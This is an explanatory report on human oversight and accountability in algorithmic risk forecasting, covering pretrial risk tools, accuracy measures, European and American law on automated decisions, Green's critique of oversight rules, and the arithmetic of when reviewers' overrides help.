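# Human Oversight and Accountability in Algorithmic Risk Forecasting

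## Algorithmic risk forecasts and the people who review them

Algorithmic risk forecasting uses a formula or a trained model to estimate how likely a bad outcome is. Courts use it to predict missed hearings and new crimes, child protection agencies to predict abuse, lenders to predict default, and weather offices to predict floods. In most of these settings, a person still reads the estimate, decides what to do and is accountable for the result. For example, an American judge may have to decide whether to release a 21-year-old woman arrested for shoplifting until trial or keep her in jail. She has one earlier conviction for a misdemeanour (a minor crime) and another charge pending, and she missed a court hearing last year. Judges usually make this decision after a few minutes with the file, according to Desmarais, Monahan and Austin (2021), in *The empirical case for pretrial risk assessment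 instruments*. In many counties the file includes computer-generated scores based on her record, but the judge is free to disregard them.

Those scores express a risk forecast, an estimate of the probability that a specified bad outcome will occur within a specified time. The definition of the outcome needs careful reading, because "new criminal arrest" in her file covers any arrest before her case closes, even one by summons, whether or not she turns out to be guilty.

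### How the scores come about

The scores come from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a widely used risk assessment instrument. Such an instrument is a fixed formula or trained model that turns recorded facts about a case into a risk score. A Stanford Law School factsheet (2019) describes how two researchers hired by the Laura and John Arnold Foundation, a philanthropy, built the PSA. They began with 1.5 million cases from nearly 300 jurisdictions, dating from 2001 to 2011, and used about half. They left out incomplete records and everyone who stayed in jail until trial, since nobody can observe whether a jailed person would have missed court. This is the selective labels problem, which matters a great deal for the court records discussed later. The researchers kept nine of hundreds of candidate factors, all from the current case and the criminal record. Answers from interviews did not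 improve the predictions. The weights came from logistic regression, a standard way to estimate how much each factor shifts the odds of a yes-or-no outcome, and the researchers rounded them to make scoring easier.

What remains is a sum that anyone could do with a pencil. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), from the initiative that helps courts adopt the tool, sets out all the points. For the woman in the example they come to this:

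| Recorded fact | Missed hearing | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | not used | 2 | not used |
| Current charge not violent | not used | not used | 0 |
| Another charge pending | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| One misdemeanour conviction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One missed hearing in past two years | 2 | 1 | not used |
| Total points | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| Score on the 1–6 scale | 4 | 5 | 2 (no "violence flag") |

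In the data behind the tool, 48% of released people with a new-arrest score of 5 had a new arrest. Had she been 23, her score would have been 4 and the matching figure 30%. Nobody's risk falls by 18 points on a birthday. Jumps like that are the price of a formula short enough to print on a page, and in exchange her lawyer can check every step of it. (Courts may not in fact use the pencil: the tool's Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (2022) requirements prohibit scoring by hand, to avoid human error.)

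A machine-learning model also learns from a table of past cases, but its designers do not set the form of the equation beforehand. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain in *Man and Machine* (2026) that training means fitting many versions of the predictive function and keeping the one with the smallest error. One common type builds hundreds of small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the mistakes of the trees before it. The resulting model can capture combinations of factors that a points table misses, but it is much harder to read. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi could find only one such model in use for predicting crime, at Pennsylvania's parole board, and the simulations they reviewed give conflicting results on whether machine learning beats the older formulas. They suggest that it may not do so because the inputs are a handful of facts, such as age and prior convictions, which leave little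 hidden structure to find.

A language model that forecasts world events takes a question in ordinary words, such as whether a ceasefire will still hold on 1 March, and produces a probability after processing news reports and other material it can retrieve. It has no fixed list of factors and usually no table of thousands of near-identical past cases. Its accuracy, covered in the section on forecasting tournaments, can be measured only as events settle the questions.

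### Measuring a forecast

Calibration, one of three measures that recur throughout the research, is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a tool gives each of 50 people a 20% chance of missing court, about 10 of them should miss it; if 20 do, the tool's forecasts are too low. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) gives a score but no percentage, so a judge has to get the percentage elsewhere, and the choice of source makes a large difference. DeMichele, Tueller and colleagues (2023), in *Validation and Predictive Bias Testing of the Public Safety Assessment*, followed 20,209 people released in Fulton County, Georgia, and found that 45% of those with a new-arrest score of 5 had a new arrest, close to the 48% in the development data. In Thurston County, Washington, the figure was 26%, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Validation and Predictive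 Bias Testing of the Public Safety Assessment* (2023) for that county. A Thurston judge who relied on the 48% figure would have estimated nearly double the local risk for a person with that score.

The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen person with the bad outcome scored higher than a randomly chosen person without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose two people with new arrests scored 5 and 3, and three people without scored 4, 2 and 1. The person with the new arrest has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Halving every forecast would not change the AUC, because it depends only on the order of the scores. This is why Thurston County could have a better AUC for new arrests than Fulton (0.68 against 0.65) even though its rates were much further from the national ones.

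The Brier score reflects both ranking and calibration. It is the mean squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes coded 0 or 1, so lower scores are better. For example, if three people have forecast probabilities of a new arrest of 10%, 30% and 60%, and only the third is arrested, the squared errors are 0.01, 0.09 and 0.16, and the score is their average, about 0.087. Forecasting 50% for everyone would give a score of 0.25.

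Systematic reviews mostly report AUCs. *Predictive validity of pretrial risk assessments* (Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues, 2021) covered 11 studies of six pretrial instruments, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi put their AUCs at 0.64 to 0.73. *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing* (Fazel, Burghart and colleagues, 2022) found AUCs of 0.57 to 0.75 across the 16 studies that had more than 500 participants and no involvement by the tool's developers. Small studies and studies with a developer among the authors tended to report better performance. Only two of the 36 studies in the full review reported calibration. Both examined the Static-99, which predicts sexual reoffending, and in one the tool predicted 1.9 reoffenders for every one observed.

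The Fulton County counts give a rough sense of how good an AUC of 0.65 is. Forecasting the county average of 24.5% for everyone gives a Brier score of about 0.185 for new arrests. Forecasting the actual rate for each person's risk score lowers that to about 0.174, a 6% improvement, and this slightly overstates the tool's accuracy because the rates come from the same people. The Pretrial Justice Institute, an advocacy group that once backed such instruments, had figures like these in mind when it turned against them in 2020 and called their output "very weak guesses about the future". Desmarais, Monahan and Austin reply that the proper benchmark is the unaided judge, who is also guessing. That seems right, but the case for the tools then depends on how well judges predict, which a tool's AUC doesn't measure.

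### From forecast to decision

Even with a perfect forecast, a judge would still have to decide whom to jail. Of the people released in Fulton County, 1,679 had a new-arrest score of 5 or 6. Jailing all of them would have prevented new arrests for 784 people, but the other 895 had no new arrest. Lowering the threshold to 4 would have prevented new arrests for 1,925 people and jailed 2,904 who had none. Choosing a threshold means weighing the error of jailing people who would not be rearrested against the error of releasing people who would, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi say explicitly that this choice is normative rather than empirical.

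A little algebra shows what the choice involves. Let F be the cost of jailing someone who would have stayed out of trouble, and M the cost of releasing someone who goes on to a new arrest. Jail is then the cheaper option only when the probability of a new arrest exceeds F / (F + M). A judge who weighs the two errors equally has a threshold of 50% and releases the woman at Fulton's 45%. A colleague who thinks a new arrest twice as bad as a needless jailing has a threshold of 33% and detains her. They agree completely about the risk. (The formula leaves out a good deal, including what jail does to her job and to her later conduct.)

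Labels can hide this step. The PSA attaches its "violence flag" to anyone with a violence score of 4 or more, yet in the development data only 11% of people with the highest score had a new violent arrest. Counties also do some of the weighing in advance. Before using the tool, a court system must draw up a Release Conditions Matrix, a local policy that matches scores to conditions of release (Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, *How the PSA Works*). San Francisco has a similar document that translates the score into a recommendation to the judge (Skog and Lacoe, 2021, *Validation of the PSA in San Francisco*). A judge who rejects that recommendation may doubt the forecast, or may accept the forecast but disagree with the county about how much risk is tolerable.

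### Three questions about a tool

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi sort the research by three questions: whether the tool predicts the outcome, whether it predicts better than people do, and whether people decide better when they have it. They explain these questions with a simple model. The algorithm uses recorded facts, X. The judge sees X and also has private information, U, that nobody entered in the database, such as a gang tattoo or signs of remorse. Noise, ε, such as fatigue or a defendant's manner, also affects the judge. U gives the judge an advantage over the algorithm, and ε reduces or eliminates that advantage.

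A good AUC shows only that the tool predicts outcomes. Comparing the tool with judges requires knowing what judges predict, but they release or detain people without recording probabilities, and they sometimes decide for reasons unrelated to risk, such as punishment at sentencing. The Fulton data, from before the county used the PSA, show how little can be inferred from these decisions. Judges there tended to detain people with higher scores. However, among people with the lowest score for risk of missing court, they held 2,299 until their cases ended, and they released 372 people with the highest score. The judges' decisions plainly conflicted with the scores for many people, but the counts cannot show which were right, because the judges may have been responding to U or to ε.

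A tool that predicts better than unaided judges will not necessarily improve the decisions of judges who use it. They may ignore it, or they may follow it where it is wrong and depart from it where it is right, in which case an accurate tool could make decisions worse. A tool less accurate than the judge can still help if it catches mistakes the judge tends to make. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi read the evidence as showing that existing instruments do have predictive power, that comparisons with human judgement give mixed results, and that the effect on actual pretrial and sentencing decisions has been modest at most.

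### Clinical and statistical prediction

The comparison between formulas and people is much older than the PSA. Researchers were trying to predict parole outcomes statistically in the 1920s, and in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed the twenty or so comparisons then available. He asked whether an expert weighing information about a person informally predicts better than a mechanical rule combining the same information. The rule usually did at least as well. Four decades later, in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl reached much the same conclusion from 136 studies. But people often overstate the size of the advantage. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a meta-analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues, mechanical methods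 were about 10% more accurate on average and substantially better in only a third to a half of the studies.

The older evidence on criminal justice was also weaker than its reputation. Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues pointed out that two thirds of the studies behind the earlier reviews dated from the 1980s or before, that 89% had serious flaws, and that many used legal decisions as a stand-in for human predictions. Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues (2025), in *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments*, then pooled only direct comparisons, covering 31 studies and 45,673 risk judgements. The tools were still more accurate than unstructured judgement for violent, sexual and general offending.

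Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, argues that a crude formula can beat an experienced professional because the conditions of the comparison favour it: there are few possible outcomes, the data are machine-readable, and only the average result counts. Under those conditions, a rule fitted to past frequencies is very hard to beat. The argument also implies that Meehl's finding should not be extended to cases where the decisive fact is missing from the database.

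### Forms of oversight

Human oversight is review of an algorithm's output by a person who can change or reject it. Courts use the most demanding form, in which a person approves every case. It takes less staff time to let the system settle routine cases and refer unusual ones to staff. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, gives the example of a welfare system that refers an application when income records conflict with what the applicant declared. But the EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) also warns that many systems cannot reliably detect the cases they are unable to handle, so those cases may never reach staff.

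In institutional oversight, a body tests, approves, audits or withdraws the algorithm instead of reviewing single cases. It can catch errors that no judge could discover from one shoplifting case. Finding that a score of 5 means 26% in this county and not 48%, for example, took records on thousands of people. A judge reviewing a case can learn facts that an audit of those records would never reveal, such as that this woman missed her hearing because she was in hospital. The EDPS considers review before a decision takes effect the most consequential kind because it can still prevent the harm. In a later checklist, the EDPS (2026) asks for more formal and robust oversight where the risk to people is higher.

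An override is a reviewer's decision to depart from the algorithm's recommendation. Reviewers can override too rarely or too often. Automation bias is following automated advice when other available evidence shows it to be wrong. Algorithm aversion is rejecting an algorithm's advice in favour of human judgement that is no more accurate. Portela, Castillo and colleagues (2022) note in *A Comparative User Study of Human Predictions in Algorithm-Supported Recidivism Risk Assessment* that this aversion can set in after people see the algorithm make a single mistake. An override rate alone cannot identify either fault, because a judge who accepts 95% of recommendations may be accepting them without scrutiny or may have examined each file closely and agreed.

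Accountability is the duty to explain and justify a judgement to others who can impose consequences. The judge has this duty to a higher court and, in many American states, to voters. The county that chose the tool and set its thresholds has it too, but is seldom called to account when a release goes badly. The EDPS cautions against adding a human reviewer to deflect responsibility for what the system does. This could easily happen in pretrial hearings, because county officials can say that the judge was free to ignore the score, and the judge can say that the score was low.

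## Legal duties of human review and the dispute over them

Legislators in Europe, Britain and the United States have mostly tried to keep algorithmic decisions accountable by requiring a person to take part in them. The rules differ in how much that person must do, and hardly any require evidence that the person can do it.

The most widely copied rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person must be able to have a human intervene, give their view and contest the decision.

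The word "solely" matters because a bank can have a clerk sign every refusal that a computer recommends, then say that a human made the decision. In 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) partly closed this loophole.

### When a credit score is itself a decision

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that estimates how likely people are to repay a loan and passes the estimates to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase some that she considered incorrect. The company told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients made the lending decisions. The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, so she went to the administrative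 court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether calculating the score could itself be a decision under Article 22.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, the CJEU held that calculating a credit score can itself be a decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if lenders draw strongly on the score. Article 22 applies to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. The GDPR does not define "decision", but its preamble counts the automatic refusal of an online credit application as one. Partly for that reason, the judges read the word broadly and concluded that it could cover the result of calculating a probability. Nobody disputed that the calculation was automatic. The effect on the applicant was less obvious, because SCHUFA calculated the score but did not itself refuse anyone a loan. The judges relied on the Wiesbaden court's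 finding that banks refused a consumer's application in almost all cases when the score was insufficient, and concluded that a score used in this way significantly affects the applicant.

The judges also wanted to avoid a gap in protection. If the score were only a preparatory step and the bank's refusal were the decision, SCHUFA would owe OQ no explanation, and the bank could not give her one because lenders generally don't know how the score was produced. Treating the score as the decision puts the duty to explain on the company that has the information. It also means that a clerk's signature at the bank no longer takes the score outside Article 22 unless the bank's staff often depart from the score.

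The CJEU left OQ's own case to the Wiesbaden court. As MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* explains, that court still had to establish whether the score had played a determining role in the decision to refuse her, whether an exception applied, and whether SCHUFA met the exception's conditions. The Wiesbaden judges already had serious doubts about the German law on scoring, which regulates how a score may be used but not how an agency produces it.

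The ruling sets no numerical threshold for "draws strongly". A lender that turns down 97 of every 100 low scorers is surely covered, but it is unclear whether one that turns down 70 is. A refusal rate, like an override rate, cannot distinguish careful agreement from rubber-stamping, and the ruling treats the two alike. That seems fair to applicants, who need an explanation either way, but banks will learn little from the ruling about what good review involves.

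### What the applicant must be told

A second credit case concerned the explanation a company must give for an automated assessment. An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment company, rated the customer's credit standing as too low. Yet the information the company gave the customer showed a very good credit standing, according to the Austrian court that referred the case to the CJEU. According to the CJEU's press release on the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company had to describe the procedure and principles it had actually applied, clearly enough for the customer to understand which personal data it had used and how.

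The CJEU suggested telling the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result. It ruled that handing over the algorithm or describing every step in detail would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. Working out the effect of different data is easy with a points table like the PSA's, but a model made of hundreds of decision trees has to be run again with altered inputs. If the company claims trade secrecy, it must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

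The judges tied the right to an explanation to the right to contest a decision, reasoning that people cannot effectively challenge a decision without knowing the reasons for it. The explanation is therefore for the person assessed, who may know that an entry is false when no reviewer could.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending Article 22 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), who works for the civil liberties network European Digital Rights (EDRi), objects in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance* that a company could then justify automation as "necessary" simply because it had designed its service that way. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed the apparent removal of the changes to Article 22 from an early compromise text in the Council, where national governments negotiate. Governments agreed their negotiating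 position in October 2026, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. Talks will begin once the European Parliament has adopted its own, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. The existing Article 22 remains in force until the Council and Parliament agree on a change.

### Duties placed on the reviewer

The EU's AI Act describes the reviewer's job in more detail. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The high-risk list includes credit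 scoring, eligibility for public benefits and police tools that assess the risk of reoffending.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus On AI* reported that by that spring both the Parliament and the Council wanted to postpone them. The EU adopted the amendment on 29 June 2026, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. It moved the start to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as credit scores and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Even then, neither article will require a trial showing that overseers catch errors. Article 14 requires that overseers be aware of automation bias, which is easier to achieve than preventing the bias.

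Britain has relaxed the general restriction on solely automated decisions while tightening the definition of them. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in the UK's version of the GDPR. Organisations may now make significant automated decisions without fitting one of the three exceptions, unless they use especially sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", and anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. If a clerk at a bank merely signs refusals, the decisions still count as solely automated, but the bank needs less justification for automating them than it would in Germany.

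The United States has no general equivalent. Its best-known ruling is *State v. Loomis* (2016), from the Wisconsin Supreme Court. A judge had sentenced Eric Loomis after seeing scores from COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment instrument, and Loomis objected that he could not check its secret formula. The court allowed judges to consider the scores if each report carries written warnings about the tool's limits, the score does not determine the sentence, and the judge gives independent reasons for the sentence. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017, so the ruling stands, but it binds only Wisconsin courts.

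In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which governs federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people. Agencies must test such systems before use, monitor them, train their operators and provide suitable human oversight, though officials may grant waivers. The memorandum does not cover state courts or private lenders. State legislatures are adding their own rules. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes human review as fast becoming the default safeguard in American government.

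Human review is least regulated in intelligence analysis. The AI Act exempts systems used only for national security. In the United States, a White House framework of October 2024 barred agencies from circulating analysis based solely on AI output unless they warned the reader, which is closer to a labelling duty than a duty of review. *Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis* (2023), published by Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, offers advice on the subject but has no legal force.

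### Why the law wants a person

Legislators and courts give several reasons for requiring human review, and these reasons call for different kinds of reviewer. One is error correction, since a person may notice a false entry or an absurd result. Another is that judges and social workers have to apply the same rules to everyone and still respond to circumstances that no rule anticipated, while a formula can only apply the rules. A third is dignity, since many people find it degrading to have a machine judge them. People also need someone to hear their objections, with the power to change the result, and someone has to answer for decisions that go wrong.

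Whether human review corrects errors is an empirical question, and if reviewers make decisions worse, the goal of correcting errors becomes a reason not to have them. Respect for dignity could justify review even if it made decisions less accurate, though it is hard to see how signing an unread file respects anyone's dignity. Hearing objections requires a reviewer only in contested cases. If the purpose is to have someone answer for the result, that person could be the head of the agency, who never sees a file.

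### Green's critique

Legal scholars and computer scientists had long complained about rubber-stamping. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues more broadly that human oversight policies fail even when reviewers have real power. Green collected 41 documents from around the world: 23 laws and bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten manuals, policies and court rulings on American criminal justice tools and the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. The Allegheny tool helps a Pennsylvania county decide which reports of child abuse and neglect to investigate. Twenty of the documents restrict "solely" automated decisions, fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green found the documents through searches, academic literature and news stories, so the counts don't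 show how common each approach is worldwide. The counts also predate the final AI Act and the British reform.

Green argues that restricting solely automated decisions achieves little because a human already makes the final decision in most courts and child protection agencies. The restriction may even encourage an agency to add a nominal reviewer so that the law does not apply. The SCHUFA ruling has since made this tactic less useful, at least where the score determines the outcome in nearly every case. A right to human intervention afterwards puts the burden on people who have already been harmed, many of whom will not know that they can complain.

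Giving officials discretion does not solve the problem either. In most of the experiments and court records that Green reviews, people struggle to tell good recommendations from bad ones, and judges often override advice to release a defendant. Green acknowledges a study in Allegheny County in which staff overrode many erroneous scores, but cites contrary evidence.

None of the seven documents defines "meaningful" review precisely. Together, they suggest a reviewer who can disagree with the algorithm, understands it and weighs all the other relevant information. Judges can already disagree with the algorithm, but in some experiments explanations have led people to trust wrong recommendations more, and training reduces automation bias without eliminating it. Green traces the difficulty to a mismatch that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983, in which an organisation adopts a machine because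 it outperforms the staff, then asks the same staff to catch its mistakes.

Some guidance treats very frequent agreement with the algorithm as a sign that the decision is really automated, which in effect means reviewers should disagree regularly. Green responds that if a tool needs that much correcting, the agency should improve it or stop using it.

According to the second half of the critique, ineffective review reassures legislators and judges enough to let through tools they would otherwise reject, and it moves responsibility from the people who chose the tool to the staff who operate it. Agency heads and vendors can then take credit for successes and blame the staff for failures. The Austrian employment service, for example, praised its algorithm for profiling jobseekers as objective and precise, but when critics objected, it described the output as only a second opinion.

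*Loomis* is Green's main example. The Wisconsin judges worried that COMPAS might be inaccurate and biased, and relied on sentencing judges' discretion to address this. They upheld the sentence because the trial judge would have imposed it without the scores. Green sees a contradiction here, because a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, and there is no reason to use one that changes none. This is a strong objection to the court's reason for upholding the sentence. It is weaker against the rule that other reasons must independently support the sentence, because those reasons will often support a range of sentences, and a score could influence the choice within that range. But a defendant would find it very hard to show that the score had done more than influence that choice.

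### Institutional oversight before use

Green proposes putting institutional oversight first, without removing reviewers and leaving algorithms to run alone. Before using a tool, an agency would have to show in a written report that the tool crosses no "red line" (Green cites police facial recognition as a use that many critics want banned outright) and that it suits the decision. Suitability depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is, which Green judges by rigorous testing, transparency and the stakes.

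| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or solely human; algorithm only where rigorous research shows a benefit | Solely human |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or solely algorithmic | Mainly or solely human; algorithm only where rigorous research shows a benefit |

If people will work with the algorithm, the agency also needs evidence that the combination improves decisions. Green suggests running experiments with laypeople, which are quick and cheap, then with the officials who would use the tool, and monitoring overrides once it is in use. Under his proposal, the public or an elected body must then approve the agency's report. Since 2018, Cambridge, Massachusetts, has similarly required city departments to publish a report and get the city council's approval for surveillance technology. Bail decisions would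 probably fall in the right-hand column, since judges weigh more than risk. Under Green's scheme, judges would therefore keep deciding bail without a tool until the county had evidence that they decide better with one.

### Replies to Green

Green's evidence mainly concerns error correction, and it does much less to weaken the case for human review as a way for people to contest decisions. A person who discovers that their file contains someone else's conviction needs an official with the power to reopen the decision. Even if officials are generally poor at spotting bad forecasts unprompted, in this case the person has already found the error and the official only has to check it.

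Green's scheme also sets an uneven burden of proof, because it requires evidence that an algorithm is worth using but no such evidence for the unaided judgement of the official it would assist. Yet Green accepts that algorithms can predict more accurately than public servants, and the meta-analysis by Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues found risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgement. Keeping the old procedure while waiting for proof also harms people, though this harm is harder to see because no new system caused it. Green rightly notes that an agency can pursue other reforms in the meantime, but that doesn't settle how a county should handle next week's bail hearings.

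In some fields, the evidence needed to justify using a tool may never be available. Dstl's researchers tried to measure whether AI helped intelligence analysts and found controlled experiments less useful than they had hoped. They often had too few analysts for statistically significant results, and they rarely knew what would have happened if someone had acted differently. Strictly requiring evidence before use would effectively ban many such tools. Requiring public approval would also be difficult, because an intelligence service can hardly publish what its system looks for.

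Green argues that even a reviewer who corrected every inaccurate score would leave an unjust surveillance system in place and make it look more respectable. This is a good reason to decide whether a tool is acceptable before asking who will check its output. But it does not justify dropping case review for a tool that has passed, because the approving body sees averages and cannot know what is missing from a particular file. Green's proposal seems better read as combining the two kinds of oversight, and M-25-21 already requires both testing before use and human oversight afterwards.

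Green found that none of the 41 documents required testing, before deployment, how people and the algorithm perform together. Green calls it an open question how far better design could improve review, and mentions making reviewers commit to a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's. Spatola wants agencies to check whether staff can still detect failures after long exposure to a system, and whether they have enough time to scrutinise its output. The concern comes from Spatola's own research, in which assistance that gave people direct answers was associated with growing reliance. People who had come to rely on it then missed even obvious errors, a problem that a test on the first day of training would not detect.

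Testing whether reviewers catch errors is difficult with risk forecasts. If a tool gives a defendant a 45% chance of a new arrest and no arrest follows, that does not show that the forecast was wrong or that a reviewer who accepted it missed an error. An examiner would have to plant errors that can be identified regardless of the outcome, such as a duplicated conviction or an incorrect date of birth, and count how many the reviewers find. The examiner would also need to count the sound recommendations that reviewers overturn, because otherwise a reviewer who rejected everything would score best.

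## When a reviewer can improve a forecast: the theory

A reviewer who catches many of an algorithm's errors can still make its forecasts worse overall by changing correct ones. Simple mathematics shows when this happens and what a reviewer must know to avoid it.

### Private information and noise

In the model that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi use, the judge has private information (U) that the algorithm lacks, but is also swayed by noise (ε). Suppose U typically moves a defendant's true risk of missing court 10 percentage points above or below what the record suggests. An algorithm that makes perfect use of the record will then be off by about 10 points. A judge who takes U fully into account avoids that error, but fatigue or the defendant's manner adds a new one. The judge's forecast is closer to the truth than the algorithm's if this noise is typically 5 points, but further away if it is typically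 15.

Lacking U worsens the algorithm's Brier score by 0.10², or 0.01, and noise worsens the judge's by 0.15², or 0.0225. In general, the judge's forecast is better only if the variance of U (its mean squared deviation from its average) is larger than the variance of the noise. A judge who picks up only part of U must be even less noisy to beat the algorithm.

Even the judge with 15 points of noise can improve the forecast. If the court moved the algorithm's forecast 31% of the way towards the judge's, the mean squared error would be about 0.007, lower than that of either forecast alone. (The best share is the variance of U divided by the sum of the variances of U and the noise, here 100/325, provided the noise is unrelated to U.) Almost any private information helps if it is given the right weight, but judges rarely know how noisy their forecasts are, and a judge who must either accept or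 reject a recommendation cannot adjust it partially.

### The break-even condition for overrides

Suppose an algorithm predicts whether each defendant will miss court, and is wrong in a share *e* of cases. A reviewer reverses a share *h* of its errors and a share *f* of its correct predictions. Accuracy after review is

(1 − e) + h·e − f·(1 − e),

so review helps only if h·e is greater than f·(1 − e).

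An algorithm that is 90% accurate makes 100 errors and 900 correct predictions in 1,000 cases. A reviewer with h = 0.6 and f = 0.1 fixes 60 of the errors but spoils 90 of the correct predictions, so accuracy falls to 87%. With the same h, the reviewer would raise accuracy only if f were below about 6.7%. If the algorithm were 98% accurate, it would make only 20 errors, of which the reviewer would fix 12, and f would have to be below about 1.2%. To improve a more accurate algorithm's forecasts, reviewers must be better at telling errors from correct predictions, but they get less practice at finding errors.

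In simpler terms, the condition is that more than half of the overrides must be right. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) calls this "Human Correction" and connects it to complementarity, in which human and algorithm together do better than either alone. The paper proves that Human Correction is necessary and sufficient for complementarity if the algorithm is more accurate than the human and the final decision matches their shared judgment whenever they agree. If the human is more accurate, complementarity depends on whether the algorithm's advice corrects the human more often than it misleads them.

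Campagner and colleagues checked their conditions on seven sets of clinical data. In each, clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI system's answer (a simulated one in five of the sets) and then made a final decision. The published counts are detailed enough to work out h and f:

| Task | AI accuracy | Errors reversed (h) | Correct answers reversed (f) | Break-even f | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
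| Knee MRI | 80% | 66% | 20% | 16% | 77% |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 70% | 29% | 17% | 12% | 66% |
| Bleeding risk, endoscopy | 83% | 49% | 16% | 10% | 78% |
| Inflammatory lesions, endoscopy | 81% | 39% | 9.9% | 9.4% | 80% |
| Spinal X-rays | 78% | 86% | 11% | 25% | 88% |
| Ulcerative colitis, endoscopy | 80% | 63% | 10% | 16% | 84% |
| Colorectal lesions, endoscopy | 73% | 42% | 5% | 16% | 80% |

The radiologists reading knee scans caught two thirds of the AI's errors but still lowered its accuracy. The endoscopists looking at colorectal lesions caught fewer than half, but raised accuracy by seven points because they rarely overturned a correct answer. In the four sets where review lowered accuracy, the AI had been more accurate than the clinicians working alone.

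A high h is harder to reach in risk forecasting than in diagnosis, because part of the error is chance. If 200 defendants each have a 20% risk and the algorithm predicts that all will appear, about 40 will miss court, and possibly nobody could have said which. When the records are identical, a reviewer without private information will on average reverse errors and correct predictions at the same rate. Then h equals f, and overriding helps only if the algorithm is wrong more than half the time. (What overrides actually do in courts and child protection is the subject of a later section.)

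Accuracy also gives both kinds of error equal weight. If a judge considers a new arrest twice as bad as a needless jailing, the F / (F + M) threshold is one third, so the judge can justify jailing people against the algorithm's advice if more than a third of them would otherwise have been arrested again.

### Oversight as signal detection

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, analyse oversight with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise. Here the signal is an inaccurate or unfair output, h is the hit rate and f is the false alarm rate. The reviewer's sensitivity and criterion determine both rates. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well the reviewer can tell errors from correct outputs. The criterion is how suspicious an output must look before the reviewer overrides it.

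The reviewer who lowered accuracy from 90% to 87% has a respectable d′ of about 1.5 in the standard version of the theory, but a poor criterion. With the same d′ and the best possible criterion, this reviewer would reverse only 25% of the errors but also only 1.4% of the correct predictions, and accuracy would rise to 91.3%. The reviewer would then agree with the algorithm about 96% of the time. Some of the official guidance that Green collected treats such frequent agreement as a warning sign, and would encourage this reviewer to reverse more predictions when reversing fewer would improve accuracy.

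Even with the best criterion, the same reviewer would catch only about 4% of a 98% accurate algorithm's errors, for a net gain of roughly three correct decisions in 10,000. A county would struggle to justify a reviewer's salary for so small a gain. To gain more, it would have to raise the reviewer's sensitivity, which depends on the cues available. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) distinguishes between whether the relevant cues are available to overseers in time and whether overseers can detect them. A judge who sees only a score and a criminal record has no cue that a defendant missed a hearing because of a hospital stay, however attentive the judge is.

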